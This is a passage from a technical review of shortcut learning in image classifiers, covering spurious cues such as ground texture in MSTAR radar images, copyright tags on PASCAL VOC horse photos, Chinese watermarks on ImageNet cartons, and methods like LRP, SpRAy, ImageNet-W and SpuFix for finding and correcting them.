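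The choice of network also mattered. On two standard benchmarks, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored up to 20 points lower than the best. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training more than two heads. Their figures assume that someone always picks the best head.

### Faces marked "HAPPY" and "SAD"

Aligned AI turned the same idea into a public test, which it announced in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image in the HappyFaces dataset shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, the word is "HAPPY" on every smiling face and "SAD" on all the others. The labels therefore fit two tasks equally well, recognising expressions and recognising words, and an algorithm has to produce a classifier for each.

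To do so, it may use unlabelled images, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY". The share of these conflicting images is the mix rate. One score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90 per cent accuracy. Another is average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Aligned AI reported 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent and an average of 0.903. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The company obtained them with its own method, which it had not published at the time.

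One commenter asked what would stop contestants from cropping the pictures to train one classifier on the text and another on the face. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. A second commenter agreed for benchmarks, but said that a customer buying a safety product should want as much of that knowledge in it as possible. Aligned AI replied that it meant the test as a toy model of a monitoring tool, to be used on top of a system built by engineers who know the subject, and the commenter accepted this.

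The exchange narrows the claim for the method to cues that nobody has thought of. Anyone who already suspects that brightness is a problem can photograph tanks and empty forest in all weathers, which takes less work and is more reliable than training rival classifiers. Even for unsuspected cues, someone has to say at the last step what the label was supposed to mean.

### How much such errors matter in practice

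Branwen accepts that data can mislead a classifier. He cites the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and an attribution map showed that the classifier relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the work even when the possible source of error is unknown.

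Branwen disputes the importance of such cases. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of images and vary it at random during training. They usually start from a network pretrained on a large, varied collection, where a shortcut that works for one class is of little use for the others. They also inspect attribution maps. In one demonstration he mentions, covering the sky in a picture of a tank hardly affected an ImageNet-type network, while covering the treads did. Accuracy does fall when a classifier moves to another dataset, but rarely to zero. In a 2011 comparison, a car classifier trained on ImageNet went from 57 to 36 per cent. Mistakes made in use also become examples for the next round of training. He worries more about systems given the wrong objective, since better data cannot correct the objective and a more capable system pursues it more effectively. He argues that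 if dataset bias were so serious, people would have plenty of real failures to cite and would not need a fifty-year-old fiction.

The best reply comes from MSTAR, a set of real radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. It shows ten types, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, on flat grassland. Networks classify them with about 99 per cent accuracy. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differs between classes, and that these differences are much the same in the training and test images. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the ground with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each region raised the score of the correct class. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total, with the highest figure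 in a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues then rescaled the ground so that its relative brightness no longer indicated the class. The networks relied on the ground less, but the larger ones still used its texture. Standardising brightness, the first of Branwen's safeguards, was therefore not enough here.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, ran a different test on a larger network of the same family, also pretrained on photographs. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide image, then trained and tested the network on the remaining frame of ground. It scored 73.3 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing. Because the vehicles were blanked out in training too, the result shows only that the cue is in the data. Li and colleagues' measurements are better evidence that ordinary networks use it. A network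 pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 79.2 per cent on the ground alone, although the two networks scored the same on whole images.

A second collection, of 40 civilian vehicle types, shows the harm of relying on the background. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent on whole images and 30.8 per cent when both training and testing used only a square around the vehicle. The misleading background explains only part of the failure, because the network restricted to the square had reached 94.7 per cent on the familiar scenes. Some ground remained inside the square, and the rest of the loss may have other causes.

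These are benchmarks, so they do not meet Branwen's demand for examples of deployed systems that a biased dataset made useless. But they count against his expectation that such errors correct themselves, because MSTAR has remained the field's main benchmark even though researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that methods were exploiting the ground in its images.

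## Source tags on horse photographs and watermarks on cartons

No known record shows that anyone tested whether the network in the tank story depended on the weather. Researchers did run such tests in two later cases, both involving text printed over photographs. In one, a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag, a small copyright notice. In the other, networks trained on ImageNet linked Chinese watermarks with cardboard boxes.

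The horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of them, in both the training and test images, have a copyright notice at the bottom or bottom left. These pictures came from one online collection devoted to horses, so the notice is a strong sign that a photograph shows a horse. It went unnoticed until Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on the benchmark in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

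One classifier was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes many small patches of a greyscale picture and summarises how they differ from 256 typical patches. It makes separate summaries for the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. A linear formula for each class then turns these summaries into a score.

The benchmark measures average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. On sheep, the deep network scored 74 per cent and the other classifier 50. On horses, they scored almost the same, at 81.6 and 80.5 per cent, so the horse scores didn't show that the classifiers worked differently.

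### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Bach and colleagues found the difference with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for making attribution maps. It starts with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network computes its score for "horse", and assigns that whole score to the output neuron as its "relevance". Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 6 and 2. An input that feeds several neurons adds up its shares:

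Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually the activation of i times the weight of the connection. Repeating the step layer by layer distributes the score over the pixels. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel values add up to the original score. A pixel's value is positive if it is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it.

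The rule produces enormous values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. A common fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, but this loses or creates some relevance. Bach and colleagues got their best maps for Fisher vectors this way. They also had to spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes these maps coarser than those of the deep network.

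Sensitivity analysis, an older approach, computes how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score, whereas LRP is meant to identify which pixels produced the score. To check that LRP did this, the group replaced parts of the pictures with random content, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order. Planted cues provide better evidence of how far such maps can be trusted in general.

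The deep network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider in horse photographs. In a tagged picture, the Fisher vector classifier's map placed nearly all the relevance on the copyright notice in the bottom-left corner. The same corner stood out when the group averaged the maps of many horse photographs.

### Removing the tag and pasting it on a car

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, named the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. When the researchers removed the source tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the relevance map stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed.

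In the reverse test, researchers placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse in this picture, but it detected one after they added the source tag. Since the two versions differ only in the tag, it must have changed the decision. The meadow may have contributed, however, and the same tag might not have been enough on a picture of a car in a city street.

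These edits involve a handful of images. For broader evidence, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared test photographs of horses with and without the notice. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the notice, while the deep network did about equally well on both sets. Because the photographs were not edited, other differences between the sets could contribute to this result. But it agrees with the edits and the maps, and together they make a convincing case that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the notice.

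The classifier probably used the source tag to recognize some horse images and other features to recognize the rest. Almost all images with the tag show horses, but only about 20% of horse images have the tag, so a classifier that used only the tag would miss most horses.

Such a cue can have little effect on accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports results for networks trained to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark on different shares of the training images. When 25 per cent of them had the watermark, adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 per cent, although the attribution maps already ranked it among the most relevant parts of the picture. At the highest shares, the change reached 50 per cent because the network classified every picture with the watermark as a zebra and every picture without it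 as a horse.

### Clustering the maps

Somebody had to look at the right attribution maps to spot the copyright notice. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups, to make such discoveries less dependent on luck.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image of the class and shrinks the maps to a common size, here 20 by 20 values. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. If W is the table of these links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal table with each map's number of links, the method examines the matrix

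L = D − W.

L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group, so three groups with no links between them give three zero eigenvalues. Real groups usually share a few links, so their eigenvalues are slightly above zero, followed by a jump to larger ones. The position of the jump gives an estimate of the number of groups, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group. In practice, the researchers used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides whether the strategy makes sense.

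SpRAy found four groups of pictures for the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" class. In one group, the relevance was on a horse and rider. Another contained pictures with hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two, the relevance was on the copyright notice, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged pictures, because the notice covers few pixels. Clustering the relevance maps worked better because they leave out most of what the classifier ignored.

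The method also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had extended each picture by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, the added strips were mostly plain blue sky, and the network used them as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the strips differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

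SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it works well for finding a notice in a fixed corner or a strip along an edge. A cue that appears in a different place in every picture would probably be harder to find. The clusters also show only which patterns are frequent, so a person has to look at them to tell a good strategy, such as "horse with rider", from a bad one, such as "copyright notice".

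### Chinese characters on cardboard boxes

Bach and colleagues suggested that deep networks rely more on the features of natural images than on low-level ones such as copyright text. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave more specific reasons why the two classifiers differed on horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier represents each area of the picture with separate numbers, which makes a mark in a fixed place easy to use, and its training dataset, PASCAL VOC, is small. The deep network had already been trained on similar animals, including zebras, from ImageNet. If this second explanation is right, a deep network could well depend on text that appeared in its training data.

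Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, naming carton factories or people to contact there. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) conjecture that the link between watermark and class reflects a real pattern on the web, where pictures of cartons often carry such watermarks. ImageNet's search queries in several languages may have helped bring these pictures into the dataset. The labels are correct, since the photographs do show cartons.

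This discovery seems to predate Li and colleagues, who present it as new. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), earlier researchers had used SpRAy to find that VGG16, a widely used ImageNet network, relied on the characters to recognise cartons. Carton images also often have a web address or a time stamp in the bottom-right corner. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to datasets of ImageNet's size.

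None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark. This is unusual, because a random sample from the same source would normally include it. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labels only 48 per cent of these cartons correctly, compared with 76 per cent of all validation images. The validation results therefore contained a sign of the problem, but a low score on one class can have many causes.

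Attribution maps were also less helpful for the cartons than for the horse photographs. They highlighted the watermarked area, but the watermark lies on top of the carton, so a map cannot easily show which of the two affected the classification.

### ImageNet-W and its results

To separate the effect of the text from that of the box, Li and colleagues made a test set called ImageNet-W. They printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in half-transparent white across the middle of each of the 50,000 validation images and kept the labels the same. Because each picture exists with and without the text, any difference in a network's predictions between the two versions must come from the text.

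The main figures they report are the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes, which should be negative if the text leads models to label other objects "carton", and the change in accuracy on cartons alone, which should be positive. Over 19 models, these changes average −10.7 and +26.7 percentage points. The following selection shows how much the models differ.

| Model | Training | Accuracy without text (%) | Change with text, all classes (points) | Change with text, cartons (points) |
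|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | ImageNet without labels; last layer with labels | 74.6 | −20.7 | +44 |
| RegNet | ImageNet with labels | 80.8 | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet, SEER | 1 billion other images, then ImageNet | 83.3 | −6.5 | +18 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet with labels | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | ImageNet with labels | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
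| Vision transformer, MAE | ImageNet without labels, then with labels | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| Vision transformer, SWAG | 3.6 billion other images, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captioned images | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion captioned images from LAION | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |

The drop in accuracy over all classes is a poor measure of the carton shortcut, because text across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object and can confuse a network in other ways. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, while its average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6, so it probably labelled many of the pictures it got wrong as something other than carton. The large vision transformers lost much less accuracy overall, yet those trained only on ImageNet gained about as much on cartons as RegNet did. They seem to cope better with text on a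 picture, but not to be much better at ignoring the link between this kind of text and cartons.

The change on cartons is more specific, but it was measured on only 50 images, so each image counts for two percentage points. ResNet-50's rise from 48 to 88 per cent means it classified 20 more cartons correctly, and CLIP's 12-point gain means six more.

Tests with other text help separate the two effects. English text lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy on cartons by 8. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered overall accuracy by a similar 6.1 points but raised accuracy on cartons by 22. Korean text raised carton accuracy by 34 points, Japanese by 18 and Arabic by only 4. Li and colleagues conclude that only the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the wording matters little but the look of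 the script matters a good deal. The group chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect, so the published drops are close to the largest it found.

### Large pretrained models

Training on a billion more images reduced the dependence but did not remove it. SEER gained 18 points on cartons, compared with 32 for the RegNet above it in the table, which has the same architecture. CLIP is a stronger test because it needs no ImageNet labels. It compares a picture with the class names and picks the best match, so any link between Chinese text and cartons must come from its own training data. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, which supplied the training data for some CLIP models, and call this the first real example of a shortcut in a dataset of billions of images.

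The evidence is stronger for some CLIP models than for others. Adding the text raised the average probability of "carton" on carton images by 12 to 14 points for two models trained on LAION, but by less than 2 for the model trained on OpenAI's own data. Across images of all classes, the probability rose by a few hundredths of a point at most. When the group repeated the test on ImageNetV2, which has only ten cartons, neither of the two ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP labelled more of them correctly with the text added. CLIP may have learned the link, but it is weak and rarely makes the model label another object as a carton.

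*SwordBench* (2026) adapts ImageNet-W to ten classes and prints the name of a class, such as "church", on pictures of something else. It focuses on the combinations that cause a large drop in accuracy, and treats the overlay as a risk mainly for CLIP and SigLIP, two models trained to match pictures with text. DINOv2, trained on pictures alone, was the exception. The proposed explanation is that it never learned to use written words as hints.

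This does not show that models like DINOv2 are safe from the carton watermark. A model that labels a picture "church" because the word is printed on it has connected the word with its meaning. The carton shortcut needs only a visual pattern that often appears with a label, so a model can use it without reading. MoCo v3 also learned its features from pictures without text, and it gained 44 points on cartons after its last layer was fitted to ImageNet's labels.

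### Removing, covering and adding the text

The position of the text determines which tests are possible. A copyright notice in the corner can be cut out or covered without hiding the horse, and doing so made the Fisher vector classifier miss the horse. Covering the watermark on a carton would also hide part of the carton, so either the missing watermark or the hidden part could explain a lower score. The validation images also have no watermark to remove. Adding text is possible for both classes. Adding the copyright notice to an image of a car changed the prediction to horse, and adding the watermark to images of various other objects changed the prediction to carton.

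Adding text to training images can reduce a classifier's reliance on watermarks. Li and colleagues printed random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters on ImageNet's training images, in random sizes and positions, and retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on these and the original images. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, and the gain in accuracy on cartons shrank from 30 to 14 points. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 76 per cent.

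Printing text on random images weakens the link between text and cartons, but some of the effect may remain. Suppose that each of 1,000 classes has 1,300 images, and that 400 carton images have watermarks while no other images contain text. Then P(carton | text) is 1. If developers print text on a random tenth of all images, about 130,000 images of other classes will have text, along with 490 of cartons. P(carton | text) falls to about 0.4 per cent, which is still almost four times the share of cartons in the dataset. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, including any features that respond to Chinese characters.

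The added text has to match the cue. Changing the texture or background of the training images instead raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, because both changes left the characters intact. More generally, correcting one shortcut can strengthen another, a problem that *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tries to explain.

The simplest remedy for the horses was to use the deep network, which did not rely on the notice. Bach and colleagues recommend either choosing another model or adding data until the artifact no longer helps. Both are harder for cartons because so many ImageNet models depend on the watermark. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes and that every network it studied was sensitive to them. For fine-tuning a network on a new task, it proposes leaving out the internal features that respond most strongly to watermarks. This suppressed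 the dependence without a significant loss of performance and requires no new photographs.

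## Bird feeders, graffiti and other objects that accompany a class in ImageNet

Unlike watermarks, many incidental cues in ImageNet are part of the scene photographed with the labelled object. Hummingbirds visit feeders, freight cars carry graffiti, and koalas sit in eucalyptus trees. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes for such cues that were strong enough to produce the label without the labelled object in the picture. They found 322, in 230 classes.

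An object can become a cue for a class even if it appears in only a small part of the class's images. A feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15 per cent. The network therefore also has to learn what the bird looks like, and it classifies hummingbirds correctly with or without a feeder. It makes a mistake only when an image shows a feeder without a bird, which it classifies as a hummingbird. ImageNet's own test set contains hardly any such images.

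### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus and colleagues searched with a single ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images altered slightly to mislead it. Changing an image to raise one of this network's scores produces recognisable shapes, while doing the same with an ordinary network produces meaningless noise.

The network's second-to-last layer turns an image x into 2,048 numbers, φ(x). To get the score for class k, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant bₖ. Write ψₖ(x) for the list of products before the addition. The group collected these lists for all training images of the class and ran a principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which such lists vary most. The directions v₁, v₂, … are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each has length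 one. If ψ̄ₖ is the class average, the contribution of direction l to the score is

αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ · ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

Here the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and 1 is a list of ones. The second factor measures how far the image departs from the class average in direction vₗ, and the first converts this distance into score. In a network with only two numbers, vₗ might be (0.8, 0.6), and an image five units out in that direction would gain 1.4 × 5 = 7 points. Apart from a part that is the same for every image, the contributions add up exactly to the score:

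fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄ₖ⟩ + bₖ

The components are unlabelled, so a person has to work out what each one responds to. For each of the 128 strongest components in a class, the group altered a plain grey image to raise αₗ. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. A researcher compared each generated image with the five training images with the largest αₗ, using attribution maps for all of them. The component counted as a cue if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images all contained that thing, and the maps did not centre on the class object. For one hummingbird component, the generated image showed a feeder and no bird.

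Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet about 13 hours. The first reviewer marked 337 components, and a second reviewer rejected 15 of them.

### Photographs that show only the cue

Neuhaus and colleagues used OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, to check that these cues affect real predictions. They sorted the photographs by αₗ and looked for ones that contained the cue but not the class object. In ten example photographs of feeders and similar objects without a hummingbird, the adversarially trained network gave "hummingbird" a probability between 0.78 and 0.94. Three ordinary networks also labelled these photographs "hummingbird". All four networks labelled graffiti on other surfaces "freight car" and leaves without an animal "koala".

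This is more direct evidence than masking or adding noise, since nobody altered the pictures. But the group kept only photographs that the networks misclassified, so the examples show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird", but not how often it does. A small additional check gives some idea of the frequency. The group collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, without using any network to choose them. The adversarially trained network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole".

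A larger test, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the cue and not the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to give it the class label. The test's score, the AUC, is the chance that a random ImageNet validation image of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random cue picture. A network that ignores the cue should score 1. For the class "flagpole", where the cue is a flag, a score of 0.5 means that the network's probabilities do not separate the flag pictures from the flagpole pictures, and a lower score means that the flag pictures usually get the higher probability.

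### SpuFix: removing a component without retraining

Because the class score is a sum, one can subtract the contribution of the feeder and leave the rest alone. This is what Neuhaus and colleagues' correction method, SpuFix, does. If Sₖ is the set of components that the reviewers marked for class k, the corrected score is

fₖ(x) − Σ_{l ∈ Sₖ} max(αₗ(x), 0)

A feeder can then no longer raise the hummingbird score through that component. SpuFix keeps negative contributions because they have a different meaning.

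Another network has different internal numbers, so its feeder component needs to be found first. The training images make this possible without new labels. The first network has already computed αₗ for every hummingbird image, which amounts to a rating of how much feeder each one contains. SpuFix looks for the direction b in the second network's features that follows these ratings most closely:

b = argmax Σₓ ⟨b, ψ̃ₖ(x) − mean⟩ αₗ(x), with b of length one

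The sum runs over the training images of the class, and ψ̃ₖ is the second network's list of products. This problem has an exact solution, so the correction requires only one pass through the images and no training. The directions for several cues may overlap, so the method accounts for this before subtracting their positive contributions.

### Results by model

The table gives results for a selection of the networks.

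| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.1 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
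| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2 billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 88.2 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

More accurate networks tend to do better, and transformers have no clear advantage over convolutional networks. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, helps considerably. Its categories include bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it can give these objects their own labels. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 with the full set of labels and 0.910 after fine-tuning on the usual 1,000. Most networks' scores fell after this fine-tuning, although two of the Swin transformers improved.

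Similar scores should be compared with care, because a smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four networks that helped select the photographs, which may put the larger one at a disadvantage. A network can also have a high AUC and still mislabel many pictures, because AUC only compares probabilities. On pictures of handwriting without a quill, the pretrained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but still labelled more than 70 per cent of them "quill". For "puck", its AUC was 0.69 and it labelled all the cue pictures "puck". In most photographs of that class the puck is tiny or out of sight, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what one looks like.

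SpuFix had its largest effect on the network in which the group had found the cues. That network's AUC for flagpole rose from 0.279 to 0.819. It no longer predicted "flagpole" for any of the ten flags that the group had collected without consulting a network, and its errors on feeders and canal scenes fell by half. Its overall accuracy dropped by 0.6 points, partly on test images where the object is not visible, which the original network could have classified correctly only by using the cue. Stronger networks gained much less, between 0.002 and 0.025 for those in the table that had pretraining or more than 85 per cent accuracy. SpuFix takes almost no effort to apply, but it removes only a small part of the problem in these stronger networks.

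### Why searches of single neurons found other cues

Singla and Feizi had earlier examined single neurons to build Salient ImageNet, a dataset with maps of core features and cues. They ranked the 2,048 neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by their average contribution to each class score and took the top five for each class. Five crowd workers then judged, by majority vote, whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. In 232 classes, the workers marked 160 of 1,160 neurons as responding to cues. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the review to all 1,000 classes in *Spuriosity Rankings* and reported 630 cues in 357 of them.

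That is almost twice as many cues as Neuhaus and colleagues found, mainly because the neuron search counted any feature outside the object, even if it could not produce the label alone. The neuron search also required only a majority of the workers to agree, while the component search required both reviewers to agree.

But the neuron search also missed cues, reporting none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbird, freight car, koala and tench. Neuhaus and colleagues repeated their analysis on the network from the neuron search and still found the feeder, so the choice of network does not explain the miss. The neuron search probably missed the feeder because it ranked neurons by average contribution. A feeder that appears in a minority of the images adds little to the class average, but principal component analysis can pick up how those images differ from the rest.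 The top neurons also tend to duplicate one another. For "badger", three of the five responded most strongly to the same five images. For "groom", four neurons responded to very similar pictures, and the workers called three of them cues and the fourth a core feature.

Singla and Feizi added noise to the cue or to the object and compared the loss of accuracy. On images of a drake (a male duck), a standard ResNet-50 lost at least 41.5 points when the noise covered a cue such as the water, but at most 4.6 when it covered a part of the bird. In 34 of the 93 classes with cues, noise on some cue reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Averaged over classes, however, four networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on cues as from noise on core features. This method can show that a network uses water to recognise a drake, but not that it would label water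 without a duck "drake", which is what Spurious ImageNet tests.

### Ranking images by how much of the cue they contain

Moayeri and colleagues used their 630 neurons to sort the images within each class. Let S be the set of cue neurons for a class, rᵢ(x) the response of neuron i to image x, and μᵢ and σᵢ the mean and standard deviation of that response over the class. The image's "spuriosity" is then

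(1/|S|) Σ_{i ∈ S} (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

In the ranking for "otter", the top images show otters in water and the bottom images show otters on land. The researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of the 357 classes. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the lowest-ranked images.

The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and the models tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues infer that the training data matters much more than how the network learns. This is plausible, and Neuhaus and colleagues' tests support it, since one network's cues also misled many others. But the comparison uses different photographs, and an otter on land may also be smaller, further away or in an odd pose, so some of the shared gap could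 come from images that are hard for every model.

The cue reduced accuracy in 15.7 per cent of the classes. On average, models were 54.2 points less accurate on images of car wheels with a prominent car body than on those showing little of the car. A visible car body can lead a model to predict one of ImageNet's car classes instead. Almost two-thirds of the 630 cues are core features of some other class. Flowers, for example, are a cue for "monarch butterfly" but a core feature of "daisy". Some of these errors are due to faulty labels. A picture that mainly shows a car is a poor example of a car wheel, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest using such cases to find images that need relabelling.

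They also used the ranking to correct five networks, retraining only the last layer on the 100 training images per class with the least of the cue until the gap fell below 5 points. Retraining took minutes and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The same procedure with 100 random images per class did not close the gap. However, all the images in this test contain the object, so a network that now recognises hummingbirds away from feeders might still classify an empty feeder as a hummingbird.

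### Fifteen classes dominated by cues

For each of 15 classes, all five neurons that the reviewers inspected responded to spurious cues. These classes include ski, snorkel, seat belt, balance beam, volleyball, hockey puck and the space bar of a keyboard. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had crowd workers outline the objects in nearly 20,000 images of these classes, so that they could remove the object and test whether the classifier still predicted the class.

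The object was removed from the images in three ways: filling its outline with grey, covering it with a grey box, and covering that box with a neighbouring piece of background. The box hides the object's shape, which a grey outline would still reveal. With each method, DeiT, a small vision transformer, still gave the original label to more than half of the images. The rate was several times lower for a comparison set of more typical objects. In many of the noise tests, adding noise to the background also did more harm than adding it to the object.

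Objects in these classes are mostly small and off-centre, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour features that cover a larger area. The usual preparation of test images worsens the problem because it keeps only the central square, which sometimes removes the object entirely. If the ski has been cropped out of a picture, a network that still predicts "ski" is counted as correct. Howler monkeys and baseball players are exceptions, since they are fairly large and central. For these classes, the researchers suspect that dense foliage and the uniform colours of a baseball field are very easy to recognise.

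### The share of remaining errors

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined how often such cues cause errors on ordinary ImageNet images. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters, had made on a subset of about 20,000 validation images. The panel judged that 298 of these were correct or unclear predictions, or had faulty labels. It attributed 52 of the remaining 378 errors (13.8 per cent) to spurious correlations. In one case, the model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse, a monitor and a screen but no computer. The share was 12.9 per cent for a second, more accurate model. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

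Fifty-two errors in 20,000 images is about one in 400. The panel judged causes by looking at the images and did not alter them to test whether the prediction changed. Its spurious-correlation category also included predictions that simply did not resemble the labelled object. Cues seem to matter more among obvious mistakes. The panel collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made an error most people would avoid, and classed 15 of those errors, or 22 per cent, as spurious correlations.

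Momchil Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and ran it on 962 models. Their program checks for milder explanations, such as confusion between similar classes, before it looks for pairs of classes that often appear together, and it stops at the first explanation that fits. The share of errors due to such pairs rises with a model's accuracy for man-made objects, to about 15 per cent for the best models, but is much smaller and roughly constant for animals and other organisms.

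Part of this difference between organisms and man-made objects is probably real. Up to 88 per cent of the errors on organisms are confusions between similar species, and photographs of man-made objects tend to be cluttered with other objects. But the method is also biased towards this result, because it misses cues that have no ImageNet label, such as feeders, twigs and the eucalyptus leaves from which a classifier might predict a koala. Neuhaus and colleagues' search was not limited to labelled cues, and it found cues for many animals.

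A comparison on ViT-3B shows that individual errors are hard to classify reliably. The program attributed 31 errors to cues and the panel 52, but they agreed on only 7. Of the panel's other 45, the program left 23 unexplained and attributed 22 to confusion between similar classes. Peychev and colleagues reviewed 85 errors of all types that the program and the panel had explained differently, and judged the panel's explanation clearly better in only 32. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that cues explain roughly one in seven or eight of the best models' errors, but the two methods mostly disagree about which ones.

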